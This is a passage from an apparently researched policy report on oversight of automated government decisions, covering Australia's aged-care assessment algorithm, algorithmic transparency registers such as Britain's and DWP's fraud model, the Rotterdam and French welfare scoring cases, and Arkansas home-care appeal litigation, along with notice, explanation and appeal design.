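The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight and accessible review essential. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

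The Ombudsman also criticised the department's secrecy, finding that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results and that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that the algorithm was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. The official was right that the software could be examined, since it uses rules and equations that people can read, but only by people who had the equations.

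The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. That is the right test, because an explanation is little help in finding a mistake if experts cannot use it to reproduce the result.

The report found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. No single department can create a national auditor, so the government as a whole is responsible for part of that failure.

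The Ombudsman observed that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation established that the safeguards are inadequate. It did not check whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often people got a wrong one, so its findings do not show how often the tool underestimates needs.

The Ombudsman recommended a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

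### Three ways to bring a person back

By then, Parliament had been pressing for an override for months. A Senate committee began an inquiry into Support at Home on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch. In June 2026 the government started a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities, but excluded human oversight from it, as The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, then introduced a bill to restore the override.

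The Senate passed the bill on 2 July with the support of the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party opposed it. At about the same time, Rae promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight for contested results, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026).

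| Proposal | Who could change a result | In which cases | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Qualified assessors | When they believe the tool has understated need or priority | Passed the Senate, not yet law |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | When a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
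| Government's review route | Not settled in public | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

The bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor used the tool, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). A new assessment would help people who missed the 28-day limit because they did not realise that an algorithm had set their level. The bill's override seems mainly to allow increases, since it concerns needs that the tool has understated. That protects the people most at risk, but unless Parliament provides more money, each increase could lengthen someone else's wait.

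The government's route is likely to reach fewer people than the Ombudsman's test. An ordinary applicant whose level is set one step too low might not count as exceptional, yet many such errors could do more total harm than a few large ones. The Ombudsman's test is better because it depends on whether the result is wrong for the person, regardless of how unusual the case is.

The opposition argues that only legislation can guarantee human review. The department reads rule 81-10 as barring officials from granting a different continuing level, however exceptional the circumstances. On that reading, the new route cannot go beyond correcting answers unless the law changes. The government could make that change by amending the rules, without a bill, but it could also reverse such an amendment more easily than an act of parliament.

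The House of Representatives still had to approve the bill, as a Coalition member explained in Wallace (2026), *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*. The petitioners accuse the government of blocking it there. In August the Senate went further and voted to scrap the automated assessments, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*. The tool was still in use when the Ombudsman reported in October.

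In its interim report in November, the Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. It found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), published by the health technology site Yesil Science. The government has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due to reach parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could supply the missing error rate if the reviewers compare the tool's results with full assessments by experienced clinicians. But the exceptional-circumstances route is due to start first, so the government will have to define an exception before it knows where the tool usually goes wrong.

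Kate Chaney's September 2026 bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, would create a federal framework for automated decisions. Such a law could prevent another department from using a manual to remove an override just before a launch, if it covers systems like this one. If it applied only to decisions made solely by software, the department could argue that its tool is exempt because a delegate signs every classification, even though the delegate cannot choose a different one.

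## Public registers and forced disclosure

The Australian health department published details of its aged-care algorithm eleven months after assessors lost the power to overrule it. A public register, which lists the automated systems an agency uses and describes each one, should make publishing such details routine. It lets people outside the agency find a system without already suspecting that it exists.

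### How the British register works

Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template the government published in November 2021 and made compulsory for its departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also applies the duty to other central bodies that serve the public. Councils and police forces can file records but do not have to.

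An organisation must file a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public, such as a chatbot. This includes software that only scores or sorts cases, even if an official makes the decision. But because the policy defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms", a British department with a scheme as simple as Robodebt could argue that it had nothing to file. The UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), weakens that argument by advising that a tool's use typically matters more than its complexity.

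The duty to register a tool begins when the tool reaches its pilot. Teams may file earlier, but few outsiders will learn of a system from the register in time to oppose a trial on real cases. When an organisation retires a tool, it should update the record.

One official collects the answers from data scientists, operational staff and suppliers. Writing them up takes most teams three to five hours. A short first part of the record describes the tool for the general public, and a longer second part gives more detail for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. Before publication, the team that runs the tool, the official accountable for it and the press office must all approve the record, according to guidance quoted in *IC-373952-J4Z8* (2025), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom-of-information law. These minimum approvals do not include an independent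 check of the answers.

A department can leave out anything it could refuse to release under freedom-of-information law. Officials should imagine that someone has requested the full record, and publish what they would have to hand over. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. Under the policy, a vague answer is better than an empty field, and officials should give a reason for any field they leave empty. They should not use suppliers' commercial interests as a broad excuse for withholding information.

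### One record, field by field

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that might be fraudulent. DWP's register entry for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared on 16 December 2025.

| Fields | What DWP disclosed | What an outsider still could not learn |
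|---|---|---|
| Owner and supplier | The Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service; no outside supplier | Little of importance |
| Purpose | To find risky requests before payment | What score triggers a referral |
| Earlier process and alternatives | Face-to-face appointments for all claimants; other fraud controls run alongside the model | Whether a simpler rule would work as well |
| Human review | An official decides each referred request without seeing the score | How many requests each official handles, and for how long |
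| Training for staff | "N/A" | Whether officials learn how the model fails |
| Appeals | The ordinary appeal against a payment decision | Whether the model selected a particular person |
| Inputs | "Claim characteristics" and the results of past requests | Which characteristics |
| Performance | About three times as effective as random selection | How many flagged requests were honest |
| Development data | Almost nothing | How much data there was and whom it covered |
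| Impact | "Minimal concerns", with a link to a fairness assessment | How to repeat the analysis |

DWP withheld 17 of the 51 fields, each with the same short note citing the law-enforcement exemption. Some of these decisions are easy to defend, since a list of data sources could help an organised fraudster, but it is harder to see how the model's version number could. The department also withheld the scale of use, although another field gives the number of advances it paid in 2024–25 (1.4 million, worth £0.8 billion). *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch's summary of its own research, puts the number of people the model profiled in a year at around one million.

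DWP did not say how often officials find a problem in randomly chosen requests, so readers cannot tell from the performance figure what share of flagged people are honest. If the random rate is 4 per cent, a model three times as effective correctly flags a problem in 12 per cent of its cases, and the other 88 per cent of flagged people are honest. If the random rate is 20 per cent, only 40 per cent of flagged people are honest.

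Two of the answers also conflict. In the appeals field, DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions. In the performance field, it compares the delay for referred requests with the delay for requests "approved automatically". Software probably approves many of the requests nobody refers, and a person decides only the rest. That is a reasonable design, but anyone who read only the appeals field would misunderstand it.

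The record says that DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group and does not tell officials which are which, so a high score cannot prejudice them. But because officials do not know which requests the model flagged or why, they cannot report when it flags requests for the wrong reasons. They also cannot tell a refused claimant whether software selected the request.

Other DWP records are more open. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains what case managers see when a tool highlights an urgent message from a claimant, and what they do next. According to The Independent, the department reports that another tool, which matches claimants' health conditions to a standard list, is right 87 per cent of the time. Readers can then at least ask what happens in the other 13 per cent of cases. The template therefore allows useful answers, and the fear of fraud explains much of what is missing from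 the advances record.

### What five registers cover

| Register | Who files | Entries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Central departments and bodies that serve the public | 125 in April 2026 | Most councils and police forces |
| Netherlands | Public bodies at every level | More than 1,000 | No general statute compelled agencies to file when it opened in 2022 |
| Canada | Federal institutions | More than 400 when it opened in November 2025 | Provinces and cities; uses that no earlier document recorded |
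| United States | Federal agencies, every year | About 2,100 in the 2024 round | The defence department's and intelligence agencies' uses; states and cities |
| European Union | Makers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | No general duty to file before December 2027 | Police, migration and border entries, which the public cannot open |

The totals are a poor guide to which government is most open. The American inventories include AI office assistants that don't affect anyone's benefits, while the British register concentrates on tools that affect or deal with the public. In the American lists, agencies also report whether they have followed the required safeguards for high-impact uses, a feature the others could copy. Journalists used those entries to spot the State Department's missing appeal processes.

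Universities, companies and civil society groups also publish such lists. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey for an international partnership on AI, covers them alongside government registers. The non-government lists can include systems that agencies have not declared, if researchers find them.

The British government aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool its departments had identified by that March. Departments met the target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, but the target excluded their associated public bodies. The team that runs the register planned to extend it to more of those bodies within a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

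Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed 37 organisations in June 2026. Nine were councils, although England alone has more than 300. HM Land Registry was missing, even though the policy gives it as an example of a body that must comply. Readers cannot tell whether it has no relevant tools or failed to file. Requiring every covered body with nothing to register to file a statement saying so would remove this doubt and take almost no work.

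Departments can also file very late. In January 2025, almost a year after records became compulsory, DWP had published none. When someone asked for a list of the tools it planned to register, the department refused on the grounds that it would publish the records eventually, although it had no date for this. It published its first record, for the health-condition tool, that February.

In September 2025 the ICO ordered DWP to release the list within 30 days. Some of the tools were already in use, and the ICO did not accept that an indefinite delay was fair to everyone concerned. The government had promoted the register partly as a way to reduce freedom-of-information requests, but the public needed a request and a ruling to find out what it would contain.

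### Australia's review of 23 agencies

Australian federal agencies have a legal duty to publish the rules and practices they use in making decisions. In October 2025 the country's information regulator checked whether they met it for automated decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* covers 23 agencies that 64 statutes authorise to automate decisions. The regulator searched each agency's website as a member of the public might:

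- 4 agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making
- 9 mentioned it without confirming that they used it
- 10 did not mention it
- none had published a policy or guidelines on it

Some of the 19 agencies that did not disclose automation may not have been using it, even though they had permission. The regulator did not ask them. It looked for outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews, and concluded that two of them were probably using automation, so four of the six known or likely users had disclosed it. The absence of any published policy is more troubling, because it applies even to agencies that openly automate.

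People also learned very little from the disclosures. The regulator found that none of the four agencies (the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments of veterans' affairs and health) clearly explained how it used automation in practice. The health department, which runs the aged-care tool, had a web page with basic information and brief examples. It was among the best of the 23, but an older person could not have learned from such a page why the tool had assigned level 3.

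The OAIC recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate, with examples, and include systems as simple as calculators. Such a list would cover a scheme like Robodebt. Agencies already have a reason to follow this advice, because if they fail to publish a rule, Australian law protects people from harm they could lawfully have avoided had they known about it. The OAIC then drafted new guidelines. In *Consultation on revisions to part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*, the Department of Education accepted the importance of transparency but noted that the draft would significantly change what agencies publish.

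Since February 2025, most Australian agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. Many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### What outsiders obtained

The most useful link in DWP's record leads to an assessment that the department had long resisted publishing. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* shows that when members of parliament asked about early trials of the advances model, a minister refused to release the results on the grounds that fraudsters could exploit them. DWP later said in its annual report that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns, but it withheld the analysis for the same reason, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

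The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* explains that the department promised to publish its bias analysis after criticism from a parliamentary committee. An assessment followed in July 2025.

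Outsiders in the Netherlands and France learned more because they obtained the systems themselves. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. After the city stopped using the model, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained it and its training data. Lighthouse Reports later examined Amsterdam's Smart Check.

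The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of a person. The reporters could change one fact about a person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. In their 2023 investigation, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could move someone up the ranking. A register entry might have listed gender and language among the inputs, but it would not have shown how much each raised or lowered the score.

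France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores every household it pays on the likelihood of an overpayment, and uses the scores to choose whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used the country's document-access law to obtain the source code of two older versions of the scoring program. In an analysis published in 2023, the group calculated scores for invented families and found that low income, unemployment, and combining work with a disability benefit all raised them.

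Some of this may reflect real differences in error rates, since benefits that depend on changing earnings are easy to get wrong. But the agency still checks people more often because they are poor, a political choice that nobody had put to the public. In 2024 a group of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

Courts can also order an agency to disclose a formula. Idaho cut the home-care budgets of many disabled people in the early 2010s and at first called the formula behind the cuts a trade secret. After a federal court ordered the state to release it in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, experts found that the state had built the formula from badly flawed data.

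These routes are slow and often fail. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes a year of requests for information about a Home Office tool that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement. The campaign group eventually got some documents. When another person asked for the tool's business rules, the Home Office withheld part of them to protect immigration controls, and the regulator, the ICO, upheld that decision in *IC-304527-Q0F2* (2024).

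### Describing a system and reproducing its results

Few register entries would let an outside expert reproduce a person's result, the Ombudsman's test for the aged-care algorithm.

| What the agency releases | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A description | Learn the tool's purpose, its owner and the role of staff | DWP's advances record |
| Code with rules and weights | Work out the result for one person | Older French scores |
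| A working model | Run thousands of invented people through it | Rotterdam |
| Training data | Check whom the model learned from | Rotterdam |

Outsiders can find a fault from a description alone if the fault lies in a simple rule and the agency describes that rule exactly. Any welfare lawyer who read "We divide annual income equally between fortnights" would have seen what was wrong with Robodebt. But when a result depends on hundreds of weighted inputs, as in Rotterdam, outsiders have to run the model to find the fault.

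Reproducing the results shows what the software does with a set of facts, but not whether the agency's facts are right or how closely officials follow the output. An analyst also needs figures on real decisions. Training data describe real people, so an agency normally should not publish them even if it publishes the code.

### Objections to publishing more

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could help people game the system. If DWP revealed that it never checked requests below a certain amount, fraudsters would ask for slightly less. But the risk depends on what is disclosed. Claimants cannot easily change their age to lower a score, and publishing error rates for each age group would not show them how to cheat. DWP's conduct also weakens its case against disclosure, since it refused for years to release fairness results and then published an assessment while the model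 was still running.

Agencies also worry that hackers could use technical details. The UK government's guidance calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and adds that if such general information could endanger a tool, the tool probably has faults that need fixing anyway. This is a good answer for register entries but less convincing for complete source code, which could contain passwords or reveal how systems connect, so an agency should review code before releasing it.

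The ATRS need not expose vendors' secrets, because it requires only a general description of a product. The guidance suggests going through the questions with a reluctant supplier to show this. A working model is more valuable to a competitor than a description, but the agency can address that concern by writing access for outside testers into the contract before it buys.

Another complaint is that hardly anyone reads these records. According to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, the British government's research with the public found that people might not look for the information themselves, but wanted specialists to examine it for them. A register with a few dozen expert readers can therefore still be useful if it contains enough information for them to work with.

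Tiered access partly addresses all the objections about secrecy. The public gets a description and the overall results, while auditors or approved researchers see the confidential parts. Members of parliament proposed something similar when they asked DWP to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary", as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports.

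The IMA (2026), a watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked whether the advances model used nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. DWP showed it classified information, partly during a visit. In August 2026, the watchdog reported that it was satisfied nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor, but it could not publish the evidence.

That assurance is narrower than it seems. DWP acknowledged in its published analysis that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Both findings can be true, because other facts about a claim can be more common among foreign nationals. Someone would need to run the model with different inputs to find out which facts cause the gap and whether they predict fraud well enough to justify it.

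An agency could let approved researchers do this on its own computers and publish the results for each group, without revealing the weights. It could also release old versions after a fixed delay, as the French case suggests. The delay would have to be longer if the current version still used most of the same inputs.

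## Notice, explanation and appeal

A register entry helps researchers study a system in general, but someone who has just lost care or income needs to know what happened in their own case and how to change it. An appeal is the human checkpoint that the affected person sets off. For it to work, five things have to happen:

1. The person learns that software played a part.
2. The agency gives reasons specific enough to dispute.
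3. The person can ask for a human, and the human checks the output.
4. The benefit continues in the meantime, where the law allows.
5. The case reaches someone with the power to decide differently.

### Learning that software played a part

People can appeal against a refusal without knowing that software produced it, but they may then dispute the wrong thing. In the rent-allowance example, a flatmate might send in more payslips, which would not help because the program has the right incomes but adds them up under the wrong rule.

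People in Britain often don't know that AI is affecting them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The committee found that many regulators each deal with some of the harms from AI but nobody coordinates their work, which leaves some people without redress. Its news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that people lack effective ways to challenge decisions made with AI.

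The committee wants a new law and a single regulator that people could approach with concerns. It also wants stronger safeguards on automated decisions, including clearer rules on the right to human intervention, because having a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful involvement. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, describes a further proposal, a duty on organisations to state when they are using AI and explain fully what they are using it for. Under that duty, the flatmate would learn that software had assessed the claim, but not why the software had refused it.

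The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond and had not done so by 17 November. In September, its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a different committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Reasons a person can dispute

The Arkansas home-care cases show what happens when a notice leaves out the reasons. Through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, the state pays aides to wash, dress and feed elderly and disabled people so that they can stay out of nursing homes. For about 17 years nurses used their discretion to set each person's hours, often up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced that discretion with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorted people into tiers with fixed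 hours.

Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours of care. One was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The department cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an account by her lawyers, reports that the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, examined her case during the trial and found that the department's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have.

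The judge ordered the department to restore her hours unless it explained the cut in writing. The explanation had to use plain terms, identify the part of the method that applied, and be as specific as practicable about her health and the reduced benefits. With such a notice, a family can compare the recorded health conditions with the actual ones and dispute any omissions.

Courts in other states have faulted similar notices. The Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a later federal appeal ruling on the Arkansas programme, collects several examples:

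| State | What was wrong with the notice | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 2008 | Did not show how and why the agency had reached its decision | Overturned a refusal to grant an injunction |
| North Carolina, 2012 | People could not understand the score or how the agency had reached it | Granted an injunction |
| Idaho, 2015 | Did not explain why individual budgets had fallen | Upheld an injunction |
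| Illinois, 2015 | Stated only that the cut followed from an assessment and medical documents | Let the claim go ahead |

Better notices leave the algorithm in place, however. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Jacobs won her claims about notice but lost separate claims about whether the programme had ascertainable standards, so the department could keep using RUGs if it explained the results. Few appellants will have the algorithm's inventor as a witness, and without one a misplaced tier would usually be much harder to expose.

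A victory in court can also take years to reach the people it is meant to help. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), the Idaho case began in the early 2010s, and in March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because of delays and appointed a special master to supervise it.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

European law gives people a right to reasons, but its reach has been limited. The GDPR lets people contest a solely automated decision and obtain human intervention. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt this rule is useful for getting explanations, partly because it doesn't cover the many decisions that involve a human.

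Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the system's output, so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the conditions. The system must have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

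If the rent-allowance city were in the EU, Article 86 would require it to tell the flatmates that a program had calculated their household income and that a caseworker had accepted its recommendation. The city would also have to explain the main elements of the decision, presumably including the incomes it had counted and the limit they exceeded. The flatmates could spot the mistake if the explanation listed both their incomes, but not if it mentioned only "an income assessment". Article 86 does not specify how much detail is enough, and it gives no right to pause the decision, inspect the code or have someone decide again.

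It's also unclear whether people can use the right yet. According to the online text of the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, so an agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The makers' duty to tell agencies how their systems work is also postponed, so even a willing agency may have little information to pass on.

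*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that people need a justification of the decision more than an account of the algorithm. The flatmates' case partly supports this. "The program adds up all income at an address" describes the software. A justification would have to be a legal finding, such as "you are a couple, so the law counts both incomes", which the flatmates could disprove with a tenancy agreement. In writing it, the agency would also have to notice that it had never made such a finding. But the account of the software would show a tenants' group that the same mistake affects every shared flat, so people should get both.

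### A department that would not check

An appeal can fail even when the person sends the right document to the right office. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes such a case in Australia. Mr D, as the report calls him, had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa that let him stay while he waited for a decision. When the Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, his challenge ended up in two divisions of a tribunal.

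The first division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department to reconsider. Three months later, the second division found that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department's record of the second ruling left out that reason. Its software treated "no jurisdiction" as meaning that he had never made a valid application for review, and in October 2023 it automatically and unlawfully cancelled his bridging visa.

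Mr D then tried to get someone to look at it:

- His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told him to apply again.
- It rejected his next application as invalid, on the false ground that he had no undecided visa application.
- It rejected another because nobody had revoked the cancellation. This was true, but the department could have revoked it.
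- It answered his complaints by telling him that a decision "cannot be reviewed" and that he should stop making new ones about the matter.
- It granted a third application.

His employer had suspended him because he had no visa, and the family went without income for more than two months. The department had all the information it needed throughout. An official could have seen what had gone wrong from the tribunal's decision, but staff treated the cancellation on the screen as fact and issued two more refusals based on it.

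The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that agencies need to accept that an automated output could be wrong, and to check it when someone raises a serious question. This modest standard would only require an official to open the document the complainant has sent, not to review every complaint in full. The department agreed to apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, review how it records tribunal decisions, and examine why the correction took so long and whether its safeguards were adequate.

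### Keeping the benefit during an appeal

US Medicaid rules strongly protect people who already receive care. The agency must give at least ten days' notice of a cut, and if the person appeals in time, it cannot reduce or end the care until after a hearing. *Elder v. Gillespie* concerns three people in Arkansas who relied on this protection.

In January 2019 the state replaced RUGs with the Arkansas Independent Assessment. A contractor's nurse visits the person and asks set questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign the person to a tier. Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor had each been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. After the change, the department ended Elder's care and cut the others' hours. All three appealed and asked to keep their care until the hearing, but the department stopped or reduced it anyway. Elder went without services for about two months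 and the others for about three. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit* (2022) describes them going without baths, food and medical treatment.

The department conceded that it should not have cut the care and called the cuts a mistake, but the three plaintiffs alleged that they were a practice. According to their complaint, the department's computers were set to make each cut immediately or by the tenth day after the notice, and staff failed to check whether an appeal had arrived in time. They also alleged that at least 30 other people had appealed on time but still lost their care until a lawyer contacted the department.

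In December 2022 the appeals court let the case continue. It assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, without deciding whether they were. It held that people have a clearly established right to adequate notice when they lose benefits, so officials could not yet escape personal liability. It also rejected the department's argument that restoring the care had ended the dispute, because the state reassessed everyone each year and could easily do the same thing again.

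That last point decided a later case in the same court. In August 2025 the court rejected a Nebraska woman's claim that a notice ending her Medicaid coverage had violated her rights, because she had not alleged a continuing violation (Elder Law Answers, *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*). In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026) she asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether someone in her position can sue for an order to fix the problem.

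Even where continued care works as intended, asking for it can be risky. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services gives people ten calendar days to ask, counted from the date it posts the notice, so slow post uses up part of the time. If the appeal fails, the person or their estate may have to pay for the care they received while waiting. Someone with a good case could reasonably be too frightened of the possible debt to ask. Continued payment also doesn't help new applicants, such as the flatmates, who have no benefit to continue.

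### Hearing officers and the score

A hearing officer decides appeals against an agency, usually by looking at the facts and the agency's rules. When nurses set the hours in Arkansas, a hearing officer could compare the nurse's opinion with a doctor's letter and prefer the letter. RUGs replaced that opinion with a tier with fixed hours. An officer who thought 35 hours was too few could check whether the assessor had recorded the answers correctly, but had no other basis for choosing 46 instead.

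Federal officials made this difficulty worse. During a state lawsuit over RUGs, Legal Aid argued that Arkansas could go back to nurses' discretion. A federal Medicaid official replied that the government had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A hearing officer therefore has good reason to defer to the algorithm's number. Any other number would look like the personal judgment that the programme had abolished, and two officers might choose different numbers for similar people.

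The same thing can happen without a formal ban, because the score looks exact, the officer usually cannot test the software, and the agency's witness can defend the result by describing the procedure. Australia's aged-care reviewers are more constrained, because the department interprets the rules as forbidding them from choosing a different level from the tool's.

People can get around the problem by challenging the rule instead of their own result. Seven people in the Arkansas programme did this in 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records their allegation that RUGs had cut care hours by an average of 43 per cent. They also argued that the department had adopted RUGs without telling the public what was changing. In May 2018 a state judge agreed and barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule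 properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that about a week later the judge held the department in contempt for violating that order.

That ruling protected people who had never appealed. But it concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm, so the state could start again with a better notice or a different tool, and in 2019 it adopted a different tool. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025) reports that people in Oregon who relied on home care won an injunction against an algorithm that had greatly reduced their hours, and that the court ordered the state to restore its previous algorithm.

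### What appeal figures can measure

Australia's aged-care reviews give a rough idea of how few people appeal. The 59 per cent success rate covers only the requests reviewers ruled on. Most of the 541 requests that had ended did so without a ruling, so the success rate across all of them is 24 per cent.

Assessors carried out more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, or about 50,000 every three months. If the review figures cover at least three months at a similar pace, roughly 1 per cent of the people assessed, or fewer, asked for a review and had it completed. The estimate is crude because it leaves out pending requests and includes assessments that nobody would want to challenge.

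A high success rate among so few people proves that the system makes some mistakes, but not how many. Suppose an agency cuts care for 10,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 60 win. These figures fit two very different systems:

| | Mostly accurate system | Very inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cuts | 500 (5%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Share of people with wrong cuts who appeal | 12% | 1.2% |
| Successful appeals | 60 | 60 |
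| Share of people with correct cuts who appeal | About 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Failed appeals | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |

In general, the success rate is

*ew* ÷ (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

where *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, *w* is the share of people with wrong decisions who appeal, and *r* is the share of people with correct decisions who appeal. This assumes that every appeal reaches the right answer. The agency knows the success rate and the number of appeals, which isn't enough to work out three unknowns. All it can conclude is that at least 60 cuts were wrong and at least 40 were right, so the error rate is somewhere between 0.6 and 99.6 per cent.

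A low number of appeals is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that people accept the decisions, or that the letters are confusing and the deadline is short. An agency can still use appeals to notice that something has changed. But to learn the error rate, it should have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again. With 400 cases, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for the mostly accurate system and 5 for the other, which is small enough to tell them apart easily.

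### Designing a system people can contest

Researchers use "contestability" to mean how well a system lets people challenge its decisions. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) takes its ideas from administrative law, where the agency usually first reviews whether its own decision was right (merits review). A court may later review only whether the process was lawful (judicial review). The paper lists choices designers must make, including whether people may contest the algorithm's rules as well as their own result, and whether a human or an algorithm conducts the review. It also raises the danger that a second algorithm would reach the same decision.

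In the rent-allowance example, the notice could list each income the program counted, whose it was and the rule for adding them together, with a box beside each entry to tick if it is wrong. A tick would send the case to an official who starts from the tenancy agreement and has the power to grant the allowance. This works well for a simple rule, but a notice from a system like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs, would have to leave out most of them, possibly including the faulty one.

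The agency should also change the software's default. In the practice alleged in *Elder v. Gillespie*, cuts went ahead unless someone stopped them. The software should instead block a cut while an appeal is open, and require an official to confirm that no appeal arrived before the deadline. The agency would then pay for some care that people turn out not to qualify for. It should normally bear that cost instead of reclaiming it, because the threat of a debt also deters people with good cases from appealing.

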